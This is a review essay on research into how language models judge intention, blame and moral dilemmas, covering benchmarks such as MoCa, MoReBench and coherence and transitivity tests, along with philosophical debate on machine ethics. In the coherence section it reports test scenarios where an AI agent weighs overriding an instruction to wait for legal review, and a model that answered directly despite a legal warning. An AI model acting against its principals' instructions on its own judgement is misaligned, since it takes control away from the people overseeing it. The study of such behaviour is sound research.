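Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked directly about intention and looked for the source of the asymmetry. To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. If a model learns the asymmetry from people's writing, the asymmetry should already be present after pretraining.

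Raimondi and colleagues compared the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 80 scenarios from an earlier study of people, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. The earlier study had 283 participants, so each version went through the scenarios 283 times, with some randomness in its answers. The human ratings in the last row come from a smaller study, in which 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios.

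| | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning greatly increased the gap in all three models. In Llama and Mistral it remained about half the size of the human gap, while in Gemma it was somewhat larger. The fine-tuned models also tended to rate even helpful side effects as intentional, whereas people leaned slightly towards rating them as unintentional, a difference that the gap doesn't show.

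Raimondi and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next. In the fine-tuned versions, the activations for harmful and helpful scenarios differed most in the middle and later layers. To test whether this difference affected the ratings, the researchers ran a scenario through both the fine-tuned and pretrained versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned version's activations with the pretrained version's, then let the remaining fine-tuned layers produce the rating. They repeated this for every layer. The most effective replacement reduced the gap in ratings to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma.

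They conclude that fine-tuning teaches the asymmetry and that a specific set of layers encodes it. The experiment supports a weaker claim about the layers. As they describe the procedure, the layers above the replacement receive only what the pretrained version computed below it, which cancels the effect of fine-tuning on every layer up to that point. Replacing the activations at the last layer would more or less restore the pretrained model, which had almost no gap. But the gap was also small when they replaced activations near the middle of the stack. So the later fine-tuned layers don't create the asymmetry by themselves, and depend on something that fine-tuning changed in earlier layers.

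The replacement changed more than the asymmetry. Average scores on four general tests fell by only about one point, but Mistral's score on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, dropped from 56 to 46 percent, close to the pretrained version's 43.

The models may have absorbed the asymmetry from human writing during pretraining, rather than learned it during fine-tuning. Pretrained models are poor at following instructions, and those tested by Raimondi and colleagues gave average ratings near the middle of the scale for both kinds of scenario, as a model that hadn't understood the question would. Fine-tuning might then have revealed the existing asymmetry by teaching the models to answer questions. Raimondi and colleagues themselves suggest that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries that were present but suppressed. Their results show that fine-tuning is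 needed for the asymmetry to appear in a model's answers, but they can't show that the model learned it at that stage.

The results also don't settle what happens in larger models. In a follow-up, the gap in fine-tuned Gemma models grew with size, from 3.08 at 2 billion parameters to 6.07 at 27 billion, almost twice the human figure. But in Llama it was 1.70 at 1 billion and 1.60 at 8 billion, so the developers' fine-tuning methods may matter more than size. The largest commercial models are larger still, are trained differently and often reason before they answer. Outsiders usually can't repeat the replacement on them, because it requires access to the activations of both versions.

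*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran Knobe's two stories, as part of a set of 12 classic studies, on ten more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2. It scored the probability that the models' answers and the human data supported the same conclusion, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The average was 0.40 overall and 0.46 for the four social psychology studies, which include Knobe's. Models tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it almost completely, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The social psychology score pools Knobe's stories with three other studies, so it can't show how strong the asymmetry is in any of these models.

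A large gap wouldn't prove that a model shares the human concept. Fine-tuning teaches models to react strongly to harm, and a model that gave a high rating to any question about dead babies would produce a gap even if its ratings didn't depend on Bill's mental state. Knobe's story about the Nazi race law would be a better test, because people say the executive intentionally broke the law although they think breaking it was good. A model that reacts only to harm should answer that the executive broke it unintentionally.

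### Means and side effects

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models judge a harm more severely when it is a means than when it is a side effect, as people do. They collected 144 stories about causation and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers, and asked 25 people to answer yes or no to each. They sorted people's answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and counted how often a model's answer fell into the same group. GPT-4 agreed most often, at 43 percent for causation and 42 percent for the dilemmas, not far above the third expected from random answers.

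Experts had also labelled each story with the factors it contained, such as whether the agent broke a norm or whether the victim would have died anyway. To measure how much a factor mattered, Nie and colleagues took the average probability of a "yes" in stories with the factor and subtracted the average in stories without it. Models and people weighed the factors differently. ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to approve of harm the agent inflicts by personal force, such as a push, but no model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means.

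This was probably not because the models couldn't follow the stories. Given a few examples, one version of GPT-3.5 could identify the moral factors in a story with 71 percent accuracy. In ten dilemmas where GPT-4 disagreed with people, it never got the facts wrong in its explanation. It seemed to apply a fixed principle whatever the circumstances, usually one that favoured doing nothing. As in *SimpleToM*, the model did not always use the relevant facts it recognised.

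The result may be partly due to the small number of dilemmas, which differ from one another in many ways at once. In 2024, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model write matching versions of each dilemma from templates. On these dilemmas, GPT-4 and Claude 2 did rate harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a necessary means, as people did.

Later models also seem to respond to how a harm comes about, but possibly for a different reason. *CORDA* (2026) gives models an explicit order of moral priorities and checks whether they follow it. The models were more willing to follow it when that meant pulling a lever to divert a trolley than when it meant killing someone for a transplant, even when told to minimise total harm. People also distinguish between such cases, but *CORDA* suggests that the models may have a trained aversion to anything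 that resembles direct harm and may not be weighing what the agent intends. Text-davinci-003 had shown a crude form of this pattern in Park and colleagues' experiment. It called diverting the trolley permissible in 36 percent of runs and pushing a large man in front of it permissible in none, even after the researchers told it to answer as people of various ages, religions and backgrounds.

### Memory, surface cues or a model of minds

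When a model answers a question about a story the way people do, it may have memorised the story, responded to a superficial cue, or worked out what the person in the story believed and wanted. A control that rules out one of these explanations may not rule out the others.

Researchers can test whether a model is relying on memory by rewording a familiar story so that its meaning changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed that models closely match people's moral ratings of 30 known scenarios, then altered a few words in each. People's ratings changed a great deal. For example, they rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones. The models' ratings barely changed, especially those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which rated the two campaigns about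 equally. The models' agreement with people on the original scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how they would judge a new one.

Memory can't explain everything, though. The *SimpleToM* stories were new when Gu and colleagues wrote them, so the models of the time can't have memorised the answers about who was aware of what. Later models might have seen the stories, which became public in 2024, but GPT-5 still got most of the judgements wrong. Liu and colleagues found that most models could recognise the classic experiments but didn't reproduce the results. Rewording and anonymising the materials changed the scores by at most about five points.

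To test whether a model relies on surface cues, researchers can change how a question is presented without changing its meaning. Reversing the order of the answers showed that GPT-3.5's praise for the chairman was an artefact of that order. A model that has inferred what Mary knows should also give the same answer with or without a list of options, and whether or not the story contains the word "notice".

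These controls can show that a model isn't relying on a particular shortcut, but there may be others that nobody has thought of. Researchers can also look in the model's activations for representations of a character's beliefs. In 2024 Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang reported that they could tell from a model's activations whether a character in a story held a true or a false belief, and that altering those activations changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions. This is better evidence for an internal model of minds than correct answers are, because it links the answers to something inside the model that varies with the character's belief. But a model could represent the nurse's belief about the vial and still not use it when asked only whether she acted reasonably.

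## Telling moral competence from acceptable answers

A language model might work out that a nurse who used a mislabelled vial couldn't have known the label was wrong, and so say that she deserves little blame. Another model might give the same answer because people in the stories it learned from tend to forgive nurses. Both answers are acceptable, but only the first model is likely to change its answer in a case where the nurse did know.

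In a February 2026 *Nature* article, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, the ability to give morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, the ability to give such answers because of the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explains why they think the difference matters. A hospital that wanted a model to help allocate organs could not test it on every future patient, so evidence of competence would probably be the best reason to expect good answers in new cases. May does not think current systems are competent, but he allows that future ones might be.

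### Three difficulties

A model may imitate moral reasoning without having any basis for it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Training data includes most of the moral test questions that experts have published, along with the commentary, so a model may give a good answer by copying. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial questions, which are new to the model and can't be answered by guessing what people want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother. A model might associate such a family with incest, and if it relied on that resemblance, it would condemn people who hadn't committed incest.

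They also want testers to repeat each question in different words and formats. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models were highly sensitive even to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

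A second difficulty, moral multidimensionality, is that a judgement can depend on many considerations at once, some of which matter only in certain settings. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not as part of a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose building each question from parts that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. If a model's answer changes with the party but not with the day, that helps confirm it is responding to the right considerations. Adversarial questions can't provide this kind of confirmation, because a model that passes them might still fail on one that wasn't tried.

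The remaining difficulty is that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. UAB Reporter says that no clever test can solve this, so the world may need separate evaluations for different cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different problem, that models answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without a stable one of their own. Both problems could arise with the same model. A model that adapts its answers to a patient's culture could give the same answers as one that agrees with whoever is asking. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found that models agreed with people about dilemmas on which most people agree. Where people disagreed, the models relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

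Malle and Scheutz use "moral competence" more broadly than Haas and colleagues. Their five elements include acting on norms and explaining oneself to others, so a model that only answers questions about stories would have only part of it. Seth Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* similarly separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. But Haas and colleagues are stricter about how a model reaches its answers. A care robot that always said the right thing might meet the staff's expectations, which are Malle and Scheutz's starting point. It might still lack competence in Haas and colleagues' sense if its verdicts didn't depend on what the nurses knew.

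### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mostly check whether a model's verdicts match people's. The stories in these tests also tend to leave out morally irrelevant details, which makes it easier for the model to pick out the relevant ones. *Discerning What Matters*, by Daniel Kilov and colleagues, reports two experiments from 2025 that tried to avoid both problems. The experiments split moral analysis into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching a judgement, and saying what further information would help.

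In the first experiment, six models and some people without philosophical training analysed 12 published stories. Another 590 people compared the analyses in pairs and chose the better one on each task. No model did significantly worse than the untrained people on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories, removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. In one story, Ethan visits the home of a family that wants to adopt a cat. The story mentions the warm day, the sound of a train and Ethan's height, but also that the family's three children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them and try to hug him. He has already reported that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and the question is what else he should do. Answering well requires noticing that the children may need more help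 than the cat.

This time, three of the models did worse than the untrained people at identifying the relevant features. The researchers' estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features would beat the human one in about 53 percent of comparisons in the first experiment but 41 percent in the second. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the untrained people. A group of professional philosophers also did about as well as the untrained people, which the researchers had not expected.

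The reversal is modest, and its cause is unclear. The stories in the second experiment were new as well as cluttered, so the models may have done worse because they couldn't draw on memorized examples. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each story. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the reversal, but it means they weren't comparing the models with a typical person.

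Several of the same researchers later reached a more favourable conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had a language model write stories about many moral concerns, from harm to betrayal, in four social settings, and kept 1,000 of them. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each story, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated anecdote or an unrelated chat history. A model that recognises what matters should give much the same list each time, so this test needs no human judges. The researchers compared the lists using an embedding, which turns a text into numbers that reflect its meaning. The additions often changed the number of features in the lists, but their content stayed similar enough to pass the threshold the researchers had set.

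However, a stable list isn't necessarily a good one. A model that overlooked Ethan's hungry children both times would pass. An embedding may also treat "she knew the label was wrong" and "she didn't know the label was wrong" as similar, although the difference largely determines how much blame the nurse deserves. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on uncluttered stories. Lazar, who worked on both studies, concedes that the newer test may not be demanding enough, but points out that a very small model did badly on the cluttered stories.

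A model's verdict may change even if it notices the same features. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues took their anecdotes from the same study. Models may therefore identify the right considerations but fail to judge by them, much as they often identify a person's belief but fail to use it.

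### The dispute over MoReBench

MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions. The dispute over MoReBench is an example. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents the benchmark as a test of how models reason, unlike benchmarks that look at outcomes. Philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each of 1,000 dilemmas, usually with 10 to 30 criteria, such as whether an analysis lists everyone affected. A model writes an analysis, and a second model decides which criteria the analysis meets. Strong models earned only about 60 to 75 percent of the marks, and the paper concluded that their moral reasoning was still limited.

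Zhu and Lazar object that nobody knows what such a score means, because no human has taken the same test. The philosophers wrote marking schemes while the models wrote analyses, so Zhu and Lazar had models write marking schemes too and checked how many of the philosophers' points the models' schemes covered. The table gives percentages for 100 of the dilemmas.

| Model | Points met by its analyses | Points covered by its marking schemes |
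|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific and broke the benchmark's rules for writing them. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44 percent of the criteria in more general terms, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

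They are right about the missing human comparison, but the new scores are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it wrote much worse analyses. Even small models may be able to identify what matters in a dilemma, but a long list of general points, such as considering everyone affected and admitting uncertainty, would also probably match much of any marking scheme. Making the philosophers' criteria more general makes them easier to meet, whether or not a model reasons well.

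Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't test whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists, or whether the model judges for the right reasons. They give good grounds for thinking MoReBench underestimated models' moral performance, but competence in Haas and colleagues' sense remains untested.

### Coherence without a moral standard

Lazar thinks researchers have solved, or can solve, the problem of getting a model to reason well about a single written case. He is more concerned about coherence, which is whether a model's judgements of different cases make sense together. A model can easily justify either side of one case, but it is harder to justify its answers to many cases without contradiction.

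*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) proposes four properties that a coherent way of deciding must have, whatever moral view it serves. In one scenario, an AI agent monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but waiting may allow a harmful spill.

| Property | What it requires | How the agent could fail |
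|---|---|---|
| Stability | Rewording the situation doesn't change the decision | It stops a "leak" but waits if the report calls it an "escape of fluid" |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, decisions move in only one direction | It waits when the leak is small, acts when it is larger, and waits again when it threatens a school |
| Decisiveness | The same prompt nearly always produces the same decision | It acts in 50 of 100 identical runs |
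| Pareto viability | The agent doesn't choose an option that everyone involved thinks is worse, if the better one is allowed | The manager approves, everyone wants it to act, and it still waits |

The decisiveness score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels of stakes, where p is the share of runs in which the agent acts. It is 0 if the agent acts half the time, 0.64 if it acts 90 percent of the time, and 1 if it always acts. The monotonicity score is the net change in p divided by its total movement, with a correction for chance. If the agent acts in 20, 60, 30, 80 and 90 percent of runs as the leak gets worse, the net change is 70 points and the total movement is 130, so the score is about 0.54 before the correction.

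In another scenario, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer on a budget. In the third, a financial company's assistant decides whether to answer a question about data or just link to the privacy policy. Libert and colleagues gave nine models each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times. They also ran versions in which one option was plainly better. They combined the four scores into a geometric mean, which is 0 if any score is 0. The table shows the results for five of the models.

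| Model | Leak | Data question | Upgrade | Largest shift from rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 |

Rewording that left the stakes unchanged could move Claude Sonnet 4.6 from almost never choosing an action to almost always choosing it. This was the largest shift in any model, but eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. No model had all four properties in all three scenarios, and doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another.

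The models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was very decisive on the data question, answering directly nearly every time, even after the legal team had warned that its documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 always chose correctly on the data question when one option was plainly better, but it was erratic when both were defensible.

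A model could have these properties without being competent in Haas and colleagues' sense. Several smaller models scored close to 1 on the leak by doing what the site's engineer asked, however high the stakes. That may be a sensible policy, but a model that took no account of the harm could follow it just as consistently. The scores rule out plainly worse options but otherwise don't depend on which policy a model follows, so they can't distinguish a consistently good policy from a consistently bad one.

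Libert and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the four properties a floor for alignment and warning that training a model to score highly could make it rigid. The floor is reasonable, since a model whose verdict depends on wording is responding to something other than the moral considerations. But setting it requires deciding which wordings are equivalent, which takes some moral judgement. "She gave the wrong dose" and "she made a mistake with the dose" look like paraphrases, but only the second implies that she didn't do it on purpose. Coherence is therefore weaker evidence of competence than incoherence is of its absence.

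### Ranking moral values

A model that weighs moral values against each other should make transitive judgments about which violations are worse. If it judges frightening a patient worse than betraying a colleague, and betraying a colleague worse than desecrating a chapel, it should also judge frightening the patient worse than desecrating the chapel. If it instead judges desecrating the chapel worse, no ranking by wrongness can fit its answers.

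Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity. They showed each model pairs of short stories in which someone violates two different principles, such as fairness and loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. There were six groups of stories, from more to less severe, and each pair appeared in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each answer and applied three standards:

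- In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the answer the model favoured in every pair.
- In 8, the model also gave that answer a probability of at least 90 percent in every pair.
- In 13, the probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings, as they might if the model drew on several moral outlooks.

The first result is unlikely to come from random choice. The rankings cover seven principles, which make 21 pairs, and a model that picked at random in each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets. But a habit of choosing whichever story comes first could also produce a ranking if the pairs followed a regular order, and that ranking would reverse when the stories swapped places. Something like this may have happened with Grok, which ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one group of stories but second from last when the order was reversed. Across all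 five models, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases.

Averaging hid the differences between a model's sets of answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. A researcher who saw only the averages would have concluded that these three models had a stable moral outlook much like most people's.

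These models answered without reasoning first, so they might do better if they could reason. People also sometimes reverse their moral choices when the order of the options changes. Wasson and colleagues note that even a perfect ranking wouldn't prove competence, because a process with no moral content could produce one.

### Varying only the state of mind

None of these tests directly checks whether a model can ascribe values, agency or intentions to other people, as theory-of-mind tests and the chairman stories do. *Discerning What Matters* tests judgements about what a character should do next, not what anyone meant by an earlier act. MoReBench may reward a model for noticing deception, which involves an intention to mislead, but only as one criterion among many. The transitivity test concerns the model's own values. The scenarios in Libert and colleagues' study show whether the model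 decides like an agent with settled aims, not whether it can recognise such an agent.

To find out whether a model uses the folk theory in its moral judgements, a tester could vary only what a person in a story had in mind. The matched dilemmas that Fränken and colleagues generated come close. But when a harm becomes a means instead of a side effect, the causes in the story change along with the person's plan.

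Two stories would be enough to start with. In one, a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of morphine, and he stops breathing. In the other, she leaves out a prescribed drug that he is allergic to. Each story has two versions, one in which she knows that the dose is too high or that he is allergic, and one in which she doesn't.

| | She knows | She doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| She gives ten times the dose | More blame | Less blame |
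| She leaves out the drug | No blame, perhaps praise | Some blame, for forgetting a dose |

A model that had only learned to blame people who "knew" would get the second story wrong. The tester would also ask questions whose answers should stay the same, such as whether the overdose was bad for the patient and whether the nurse caused it. A control version could change an irrelevant belief, such as what day the nurse thinks it is.

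Other versions could keep her knowledge the same but change her aim, so that she exceeds the dose either to relieve the patient's agony or to get a quiet shift. To test for valuing, the tester could describe two nurses who steal opioids, one who hates doing it and one who sees nothing wrong with it, and ask which is more likely to give a colleague the key to the cabinet.

Every version would need several wordings. Some should convey what the nurse knows by describing what she could see on the label, without using the word "knew", and some should place that information among irrelevant details. Changing her state of mind should affect the model's blame ratings much more than changing the wording does. If rewording alone moves a model's blame rating by 50 points on a 100-point scale, a 20-point gap between the knowing and the unknowing nurse is weak evidence that the model is responding to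 what she knows.

Changing just one state of mind is hard, though. A reader who learns that the nurse knew about the overdose will wonder why she gave it, and may imagine a motive. The tester could prevent this by giving her the same motive in both versions, such as easing the patient's pain. Because communities differ in how much weight they give to intentions, the tester would also have to check the expected answers with people from the place where the robot will work.

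## Whether a machine must share the folk theory to act well

Many machines already work among people without judging anyone. An infusion pump with a maximum dose limit protects patients whether a nurse sets too high a dose through carelessness or with intent to kill, without distinguishing the two. This is evidence against the case for giving machines a folk theory, which assumes that a machine among people must judge and predict their conduct in terms they can follow.

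### Rules that need no mind-reading

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that there is little reason to build moral machines. According to *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), their view is that designers could prevent the same harms just as well by making machines safe. *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) compares this critique with a rebuttal by Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, and notes that neither side argues explicitly from a particular school of ethics. The objection therefore doesn't depend on which ethical theory is correct.

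A designer could also build a machine on an ethical theory. For example, a robot could follow consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. It would work out which dose is best for the patient now, and would never need to determine whether the nurse who gave the last dose deserves blame.

However, many moral rules mention states of mind. To deceive someone is to try to give him a false belief, and a patient consents to an operation only if he understands roughly what it involves. Applying consequentialism usually requires considering states of mind too. Arvan points out that consequentialists disagree about whether happiness is pleasure, the satisfaction of a person's preferences, the satisfaction of the preferences she would have if she were well informed, or a list of objective goods. On all but the last view, a robot can't promote a patient's happiness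 without working out what he feels or wants.

This reply doesn't apply to some rules. In 2014 Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson presented GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from cases that ethicists have judged. It scores actions on duties such as staying in lane. Under one of the several clauses in its principle for driver assistance, an action is preferable to another if it scores at least a point higher for keeping within the speed limit and no more than a point lower for preventing imminent harm. A car could apply this clause with a speedometer and a distance sensor. The duty to respect the driver's autonomy would be harder to apply, because the car would have to tell a driver who means to leave the lane from one who has fallen asleep.

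The rules a machine can follow without the folk theory refer to things it can measure or look up. These rules tend to give the wrong result when an exception depends on what somebody wants or believes.

| Rule | What the machine checks | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Don't start the car if the driver has drunk too much | Alcohol on her breath | She is escaping from a violent partner |
| Never injure anyone who isn't injuring someone else | Contact and damage | A patient has agreed to an injection |
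| Operate only on patients who have signed the form | A signature | The patient signed without understanding it |

The first case is Stenseke's, and the second rule is adapted from one that Arvan discusses. A designer can often deal with such exceptions by letting a person override the machine, so that the person does the mind-reading and the machine can stay simple. This works for an infusion pump with a nurse beside it, but not for a care robot alone with patients at night. The premise is therefore too broad. It applies only to machines that have to handle such exceptions themselves or explain what people did, and many useful machines do neither.

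A robot that asks for consent needs some of the folk theory of mind, but not the folk moral theory. It can find out whether a patient understands an operation without knowing that people blame deliberate harm more than accidental harm.

The robot may also need to understand blame because people will blame it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so they must interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them. If a nurse tells the care robot that it should have checked the chart, the robot has to recognise that she is correcting it and work out which norm she has in mind. Its developers could instead collect such complaints and update the program, but the robot might repeat the mistake until they did.

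### Representing a theory without endorsing it

People's judgements of blame are sometimes biased, and societies differ in how much weight they give to intention. A machine with the folk theory built in might copy these faults, including the tendency to blame victims, and repeat them in judgements about thousands of people.

A machine can have a folk theory without endorsing it, contrary to what this objection assumes. It can represent the theory by storing the theory's assumptions, and reason with it by deriving predictions from them. To endorse the theory, the machine would also have to base its own verdicts and actions on it. An anthropologist who studies a village's beliefs about witchcraft may be able to predict whom the villagers will accuse without accusing anyone herself.

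Suppose that half the nurses on a ward are on strike and half have stayed at work. Ruth, who stayed, gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial. The other nurses hear about the error first and about the label later. The care robot assumes that the strikers, like strong political partisans, will give less weight to an opponent's excuse. The figures below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

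| | Blame before the excuse | Reduction for the excuse | Blame after the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for nurses who stayed | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Predicted for strikers | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| The robot's own assessment | 70 | 60 | 10 |

The robot uses the strikers' bias to predict how they will judge Ruth, but not to judge her itself. Because it expects them to doubt her excuse, it can suggest that the manager show them the vial. If it judged her as they do, it would report her to her supervisor as fairly blameworthy.

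The robot can't avoid endorsing a moral view, though. Its designers had to make the moral judgement that Ruth's position on the strike doesn't affect how much blame she deserves. A striker could object that the nurses who stayed are the biased ones, and that 60 points is too generous. Cultural differences raise the same problem. A robot can store what several communities think about accidental harm, but it has to act on some standard when it decides whether to report an accident.

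Prediction and endorsement may also be hard to separate in practice. In a hand-built system, a programmer can delete the term for the strike from one calculation and leave it in the other. A language model uses the same network to predict what people will say and to give its own opinion, so a bias it has learned for the first task could affect the second. A tester could ask the model how much the strikers will blame Ruth and how much blame she deserves, then change which side she is on and check that only the first answer changes.

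### How freely a machine should interpret moral concepts

A machine that endorses a moral standard still has to interpret it. Arvan argues that each of the three ways of programming that interpretation has a serious fault.

Designers can fix the meaning of each moral concept in advance, but a robot with a strict rule against lying would tell a murderer where his victims are hiding. The designers could add exceptions, but people don't agree on a list of them, and Arvan doubts that anyone could write one. He thinks ordinary moral understanding is flexible by nature, so almost any strict definition will produce some results that most people reject.

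The designers can instead let the machine choose among interpretations of a rule. People have this freedom and abuse it. In one of Arvan's examples, a psychopath watches someone he despises drown and tells himself that he didn't kill the man, only failed to help him. A robot with a rule against harming patients could similarly decide that leaving a patient on the floor isn't harm.

Finally, the machine can learn its interpretations from what people do, but it may learn the wrong ones. Arvan mentions a Microsoft chatbot that learned to produce racist and genocidal statements in less than 24 hours. The example is dated, since developers now train chatbots to avoid such statements. But learned interpretations are still hard to predict. Libert and colleagues found that rewording a situation reversed a model's decision.

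Arvan also explains why high average agreement with people isn't enough. GenEth matched the judgements of five ethicists 88 percent of the time on 24 questions, most of which he considers easy. Even a machine that matched them 99 percent of the time would be unacceptable if it did something horrifying in the remaining 1 percent.

Arvan's solution is to have machines imagine possible pasts and futures from different people's perspectives, as he thinks people do, and aim to stay within the range of interpretations that the moral community has publicly negotiated. That range is vague and keeps changing. To do this, a machine would need to know how people understand one another's conduct, so if Arvan is right, a folk theory is part of the solution. But this brings back the problem of machines copying human faults, because the range accepted by a community that blames victims would include blaming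 them. Arvan expects greater processing power to let machines choose interpretations more reliably than people do. The extra power might help them find what a community would accept, but that is an improvement only if the community's standards are good.

A designer doesn't have to give a machine the same freedom to interpret its rules in every case. If a confused patient tries to pull out his drip, a robot may be unsure whether holding his hand counts as restraint under its rules. When a nurse is nearby, it can ask her. When nobody is available and the patient could bleed to death, it has to interpret the rules itself.

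### Acting for the right reasons

On some views, a robot could interpret every rule sensibly and still not act morally. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argue that moral judgement cannot be programmed because no list of rules can capture it. They also argue that even a weapon that always chose correctly would not choose for the right reasons.

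To support the second objection, Purves and colleagues compare the weapon with two soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the harm he does. The other is a racist who enlists because he wants to kill members of a certain group, though he attacks only legitimate targets. Most people would object to sending either of them to war, even if neither ever killed the wrong person. Purves and colleagues think the weapon resembles these soldiers because it can't take anything as a reason. On the accounts they discuss, taking something as a reason requires something like a belief that it counts in favour of an act, or at least that it strikes one as important. They don't conclude that using such weapons is always wrong, since a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh the objection.

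The racist soldier is weak evidence for this view. People may object to him because his hatred makes him likely to kill civilians as soon as he can get away with it, and a weapon that hates nobody doesn't pose that risk. The sociopath is a better comparison, but people may also distrust him because of what he might do in situations the laws of war don't cover.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies as a functionalist, someone who holds that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does. On this view, a robot acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right, whether or not it feels anything. People also act on beliefs without feeling them. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, though she probably never thinks about it. Semler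 treats the claim that rules can't capture morality as an objection to one way of programming machines, since a nonconscious agent need not follow a rulebook.

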